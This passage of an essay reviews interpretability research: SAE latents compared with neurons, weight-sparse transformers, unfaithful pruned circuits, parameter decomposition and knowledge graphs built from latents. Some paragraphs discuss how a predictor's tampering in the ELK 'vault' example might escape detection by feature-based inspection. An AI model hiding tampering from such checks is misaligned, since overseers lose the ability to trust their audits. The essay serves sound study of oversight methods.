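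SAEs are the main evidence for the more hopeful case. They add one crude assumption, sparsity, and many of their latents have recognisable meanings. If partial guesses about the model's ontology revealed nothing, one might expect a sparse method to return arbitrary directions that nobody could label. On this view, SAE latents are already closer to the model's variables than neurons are, so researchers can add another constraint, check whether the description of the model gets simpler, and repeat.

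However, recognisable meanings are weak evidence of progress, because latents from untrained networks can have them too. A better test of the hopeful view is whether latents describe the model's computation more simply than neurons do.

### Latents compared with neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, made this comparison using circuits. A circuit is a set of a model's parts that together produce one behaviour. Theirs was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where "The secretaries near the cars" should lead to "have" and not "has". They replaced everything outside a circuit with its average value and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained:

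$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for the two verbs, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every part averaged. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the preference. The researchers also averaged the circuit and left the rest of the model unchanged, which should destroy the preference.

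Circuits of about 200 neurons did almost perfectly on both tests, and circuits of SAE latents had to be about the same size. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they tested them against the coordinates of a layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are mixed together. Circuits made from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from those coordinates, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

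This undercuts the claim that moving from neurons to latents makes circuits simpler. But the test counts parts without checking whether anyone can say what they do, so it doesn't show that neurons are easier to understand. There would be good reason to favour latents if descriptions of them, written from one set of sentences, predicted the effects of removing them on new sentences better than descriptions of neurons did for neurons.

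### Adding a second constraint

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI warn in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that circuits built on a learned sparse basis may partly reflect the chosen abstractions and not just the model's mechanisms. They therefore trained new models with mostly zero weights, so that each neuron connects to only a few other parts of the model. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

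The models learned to predict Python code, and the team tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, the team removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping performance above a target. The remaining circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary dense model with a similar overall loss.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, then carries the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

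Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise it. Both changes caused the expected mistakes, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for a variable than a convincing label would be, because the account correctly predicted errors on new kinds of input.

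In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on small models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but some of the circuits did not describe the model accurately. In one task, the model had to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" after a woman's name. In a nonsense version, the correct words were "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got the nonsense task right more than 95% of the time, compared with around 10 nodes for the real task. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning had presumably assembled the circuit from unrelated parts.

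In another task, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first of two people. The examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so choosing the opposite of the second person's gender gave the same answers. Many pruned circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right in 81% of those cases. The analyst of a sparse circuit can therefore face the same problem as the vault's owner, because two rules can agree on every case checked when the model uses only one of them.

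Drori blames the pruning procedure, not weight-sparse training. Drori's experiments also replaced removed parts with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give more faithful circuits. A commenter on Drori's post proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary removes whichever of the supposedly irrelevant parts will do the most damage. The commenter suspected that recent work on neuron circuits has the same weakness, but had not checked.

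There is also evidence that doesn't rely on small circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in a dense comparison model.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. A critic could treat the extra compute as evidence against sparsity as a guess about a model's ontology. A constraint that matched the structure of the world should make learning easier by narrowing the search for good solutions. If sparsity makes learning much harder, it may be pushing the model away from the variables it would otherwise use.

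This inference is uncertain because some of the sparse models' inefficiency comes from engineering problems. Current hardware handles dense matrices much more efficiently than sparse ones, and many neurons in the sparse models became permanently inactive during training. One result also favours the constraint, since a larger and therefore sparser model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and easier to interpret. The critic's case would be stronger if sparse models still learned much less from each training example after researchers had fixed the inactive neurons and made the models wide enough.

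Even a perfectly readable sparse model is a different model from the one an analyst wanted to understand. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* treats the need to train new models as a downside, accepted for the sake of clean circuits. To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's variable for quotation mark type and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

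The effect was weaker in a second task. Each bridge is a kind of SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. A successful edit therefore leaves the same doubt about the dense model's variables as steering with an ordinary latent does.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Suppose researchers refined their constraints until every latent had a clear meaning. Whether the resulting list would fully describe the model depends on what might be called the strong feature hypothesis, which is that all of a model's variables are directions and each has a simple meaning to humans. If this were true, people could check a model's safety by going through its features one by one.

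It is hard to say what counts as a simple meaning. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds, and feature splitting could continue until there is one latent for every training example. In Jorge Luis Borges's story "Funes the Memorious", a man with a perfect memory invents a separate name for every number, but the names are useless for arithmetic because they don't show how the numbers relate. Enlarging a dictionary can likewise make it more exact without showing how its latents relate.

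Some variables may also have no counterpart in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the inputs on which the counter is high might have nothing visible in common. The usual way of labelling latents, which is to look at the inputs that activate them, would then fail even if the SAE had found the counter.

A system can also know something without storing it as a separate variable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A chess player may picture the board, but some process still has to use that picture to choose a move. If every such process needed another picture, the explanation would never end, so at some point the player must have the right dispositions without another picture. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer a move because of a long search through possible continuations, without any one internal variable containing the reason.

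These arguments count against a complete catalogue of a model's concepts more than against individual discoveries. The "rabbit" latent in the rhyming experiment shows that a model can explicitly represent a word it has not written yet. But a predictor in the vault example might account for tampering through thousands of small adjustments, none of which represents "tampering". An analyst who found no suspicious latent would then have little reason to rule out tampering.

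Researchers can estimate how much a dictionary leaves out by replacing a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measuring how much the prediction loss rises. The usual way of reporting the result makes the increase look small. Suppose a model's loss is 2, and it rises to 3 with the SAE's reconstruction and to 13 with the activation set to zero. The SAE has "recovered" (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%, of the loss, yet a model with a loss of 3 may be far less capable than one with a loss of 2. When OpenAI inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

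The missing part could be tacit knowledge, but it could also be curved features or rare directions that a larger SAE would find. The strong hypothesis would be more credible if larger dictionaries preserved the model's full ability and people could still explain their latents. It would be less credible if a model reliably used some fact and even a search with labelled data found no direction or small subspace that controlled how the model used that fact.

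### Variables that don't fit into one dictionary

Even if all the variables are directions, a dictionary may be unable to represent them together. SAEs assume that the activation is a sum in which each variable's direction is multiplied by its value. Later parts of the model can read each variable along a direction even if this assumption is false.

Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space, with perpendicular directions $\mathbf{u}_1$ to $\mathbf{u}_{50}$ for attributes such as size and furriness. The direction for "elephant" has length 1 and is a mixture of attributes:

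$$\mathbf{e} = \sum_{k=1}^{50} a_k\,\mathbf{u}_k$$

One circuit reads the elephant direction to recall where elephants live. Another reads the size direction, which the model also uses for houses. When the activation is $\mathbf{e}$, the elephant circuit reads the value 1 and the size circuit reads the elephant's coefficient for size. Both values are variables in the model's computation. But if a dictionary contains both sets of directions and assigns them the values that the circuits read, the total is

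$$1\cdot\mathbf{e} + \sum_{k=1}^{50} a_k\,\mathbf{u}_k = 2\mathbf{e}$$

This is twice the actual activation. Halving every value corrects the sum, but then none of the dictionary's values match what the circuits read.

An analyst could use only the animals or only the attributes. With the animals alone, the circuit for facts about elephants is simple, but the size circuit has connections to 1,000 animals. With the attributes alone, the size circuit is simple, but the elephant circuit has 50 connections. An SAE with enough latents would probably learn the animals, because the sparsity penalty favours one merged latent over 50 separate ones. Size would then be missing from the dictionary even though the model uses it.

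A critic can reply that this model has no real concept of an elephant, only a bundle of attributes, because it couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. If each animal also had its own label direction, a dictionary of labels and attributes would add up to the correct activation. But a circuit that read a mixture of the label and the attributes would still look complicated in terms of that dictionary, even though it used a single direction.

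Researchers could help settle this by measuring the attribute directions on things other than animals, then using them to make an elephant's activation gradually less elephant-like. If the model's recall of facts about elephants got worse as the attributes changed, that would support the bundle account. If its recall stayed intact, the model would probably have a separate label, and an ordinary dictionary might be enough. The elephant example is invented, but the latents that divide up the temperature curve in Llama 3.1 8B may be a real case of a dictionary that omits a variable the model uses.

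### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Another response is to decompose the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

When W acts on an activation $\mathbf{x}$, component c computes $\mathbf{v}_c\cdot\mathbf{x}$ and multiplies $\mathbf{u}_c$ by the result. One component can measure "elephant" and another can measure "size". Both values can be correct at once because the components have to add up to the weights, not to the activation.

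A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, so the method also requires that as few components as possible matter on each input, and that the model's output stay nearly the same if an adversary removes any combination of the others, fully or partly. This is the stricter test that the commenter on Drori's post proposed, applied during training.

The requirement about removal makes it harder to merge colour and shape. Let $\mathbf{b}$, $\mathbf{r}$, $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{o}$ be the directions for blue, red, square and circle. A component's reading is linear, so

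$$\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{s}) = \mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{o}) + \mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{s}) - \mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{o})$$

A component that reads zero on blue circles, red squares and red circles must also read zero on blue squares, so no component can respond to blue squares alone. An SAE latent can, because its encoder includes a nonlinear step. A component could still appear to affect only blue squares if a later nonlinear step in the model hid its effect on the other three combinations.

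*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes the first version of the method as needing too much computation and being too sensitive to its settings. The 2026 team decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report a better balance of sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders, and less feature splitting. (A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input.) They also found components that span several attention heads, and edited some by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

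*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* provides independent evidence that methods based on activations can misrepresent computation. It studies transcoders whose latents write to several later layers. In a toy model with a known answer, these transcoders could replace a chain of steps with several direct ones. If the model inferred B from A and then C from B, the transcoder could connect A directly to C and hide the model's use of B.

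Decomposing the weights still assumes sparsity, meaning that few components matter at once. The analyst also chooses the components' form and how strongly to enforce each requirement. In a forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team calls the approach more or less ready for models that people care about, but Llama 3.1 8B is over 100 times larger than the model they decomposed. In a convincing test, researchers would plant circuits for both animals and attributes in a much larger network and give it to a separate team to decompose. If that team recovered both sets of variables across several random seeds, and an SAE recovered only one set, the case for decomposing weights would be strong.

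### Whether a network has one ontology

All these methods assume there is something definite to find. To make the assumption precise, suppose a network F first describes its input in terms of certain concepts and then reasons with them:

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = R(O(\mathbf{x}))$$

Here O translates the input into the network's concepts, and R uses them to compute an output. On a strict reading, the network has an ontology only if O ends at a definite layer and R works like symbolic reasoning, such as inference in a Bayes net.

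Ordinary training doesn't require a network to have a boundary where description stops and reasoning begins. An image network may detect edges, then shapes, then animals, and reach its answer by more of the same filtering. It would then have abstractions at every layer but no such boundary. If the standard for reasoning is loose, however, nearly every layer can serve as the boundary, and a 40-layer network could have about 40 ontologies. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge a similar doubt in a footnote, noting that one must first accept that definite mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

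A weaker definition, which counts any division of the world into categories as an ontology, avoids much of this difficulty. Even a sensor that switches on above a certain brightness then has a very small ontology, with two categories. The useful question becomes how a network divides up its computation, which can differ between layers. This is compatible with narrow ELK, which requires only a reliable way to read certain facts, wherever the model stores them.

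The bracket circuit shows that a small part of a network can have a definite variable, since an account of what the circuit counts predicted new mistakes. The doubt would fade if researchers could extend such accounts until a modest set of variables and rules predicted a model's behaviour across a whole subject. If several incompatible accounts predicted the model's responses to new inputs and interventions equally well, researchers would do better to stop looking for a single ontology.

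### Relations between concepts

An ontology also includes the relations between its variables, which a list of latents leaves out. A list with "predator", "prey" and "eats" doesn't specify who eats whom. Relations matter in the vault too, because the diamond's location and a guard's belief about it differ mainly in their causes and effects.

In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) tried to recover relations from latents. They ran a biology textbook through a Gemma model with published SAEs at layers 20 and 21, each with about 65,000 latents. They shortlisted latents by comparing their activity on this book with their activity on history and geology textbooks, then used an automated judge to decide which of the shortlisted latents represented biological concepts.

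They built two graphs from these latents. One links concepts that occur together. The strength of each link is the number of sentences that contain both concepts divided by the number that contain either. If "alveoli" is active in 20 sentences, "oxygen" in 50, and both in 14, the strength is 14/(20 + 50 − 14) = 0.25. The other graph, built with a transcoder, has arrows from latents in layer 20 to the latents in layer 21 that they seem to support in a particular sentence. An automated system then gave the links in both graphs readable labels.

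Different chapters activated different regions of a map based on the first graph. Four sections on the respiratory system overlapped but had separate peaks. Winnicki and colleagues treat this as evidence that the graph captures the model's organisation of biology. However, their filter produced part of the agreement between the map and the textbook, because it favoured latents concentrated in particular chapters or sections. A graph of the textbook's words would probably also separate the chapters, without using a model. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would show how much of the structure comes from the book.

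The arrows are closer to what an ontology requires, but they summarise which latents were active and how their directions line up with the transcoder's, not the results of interventions. Winnicki and colleagues plan to add better estimates of influence, and they don't claim that the graphs explain the model's reasoning more faithfully than its own written explanations do. If an arrow runs from "low oxygen" to "faster breathing", removing the "low oxygen" latent at layer 20 should weaken "faster breathing" at layer 21 and change the model's answers about breathing, but not about digestion. If most arrows passed this test and randomly drawn ones failed, the graph would describe relations the model uses.
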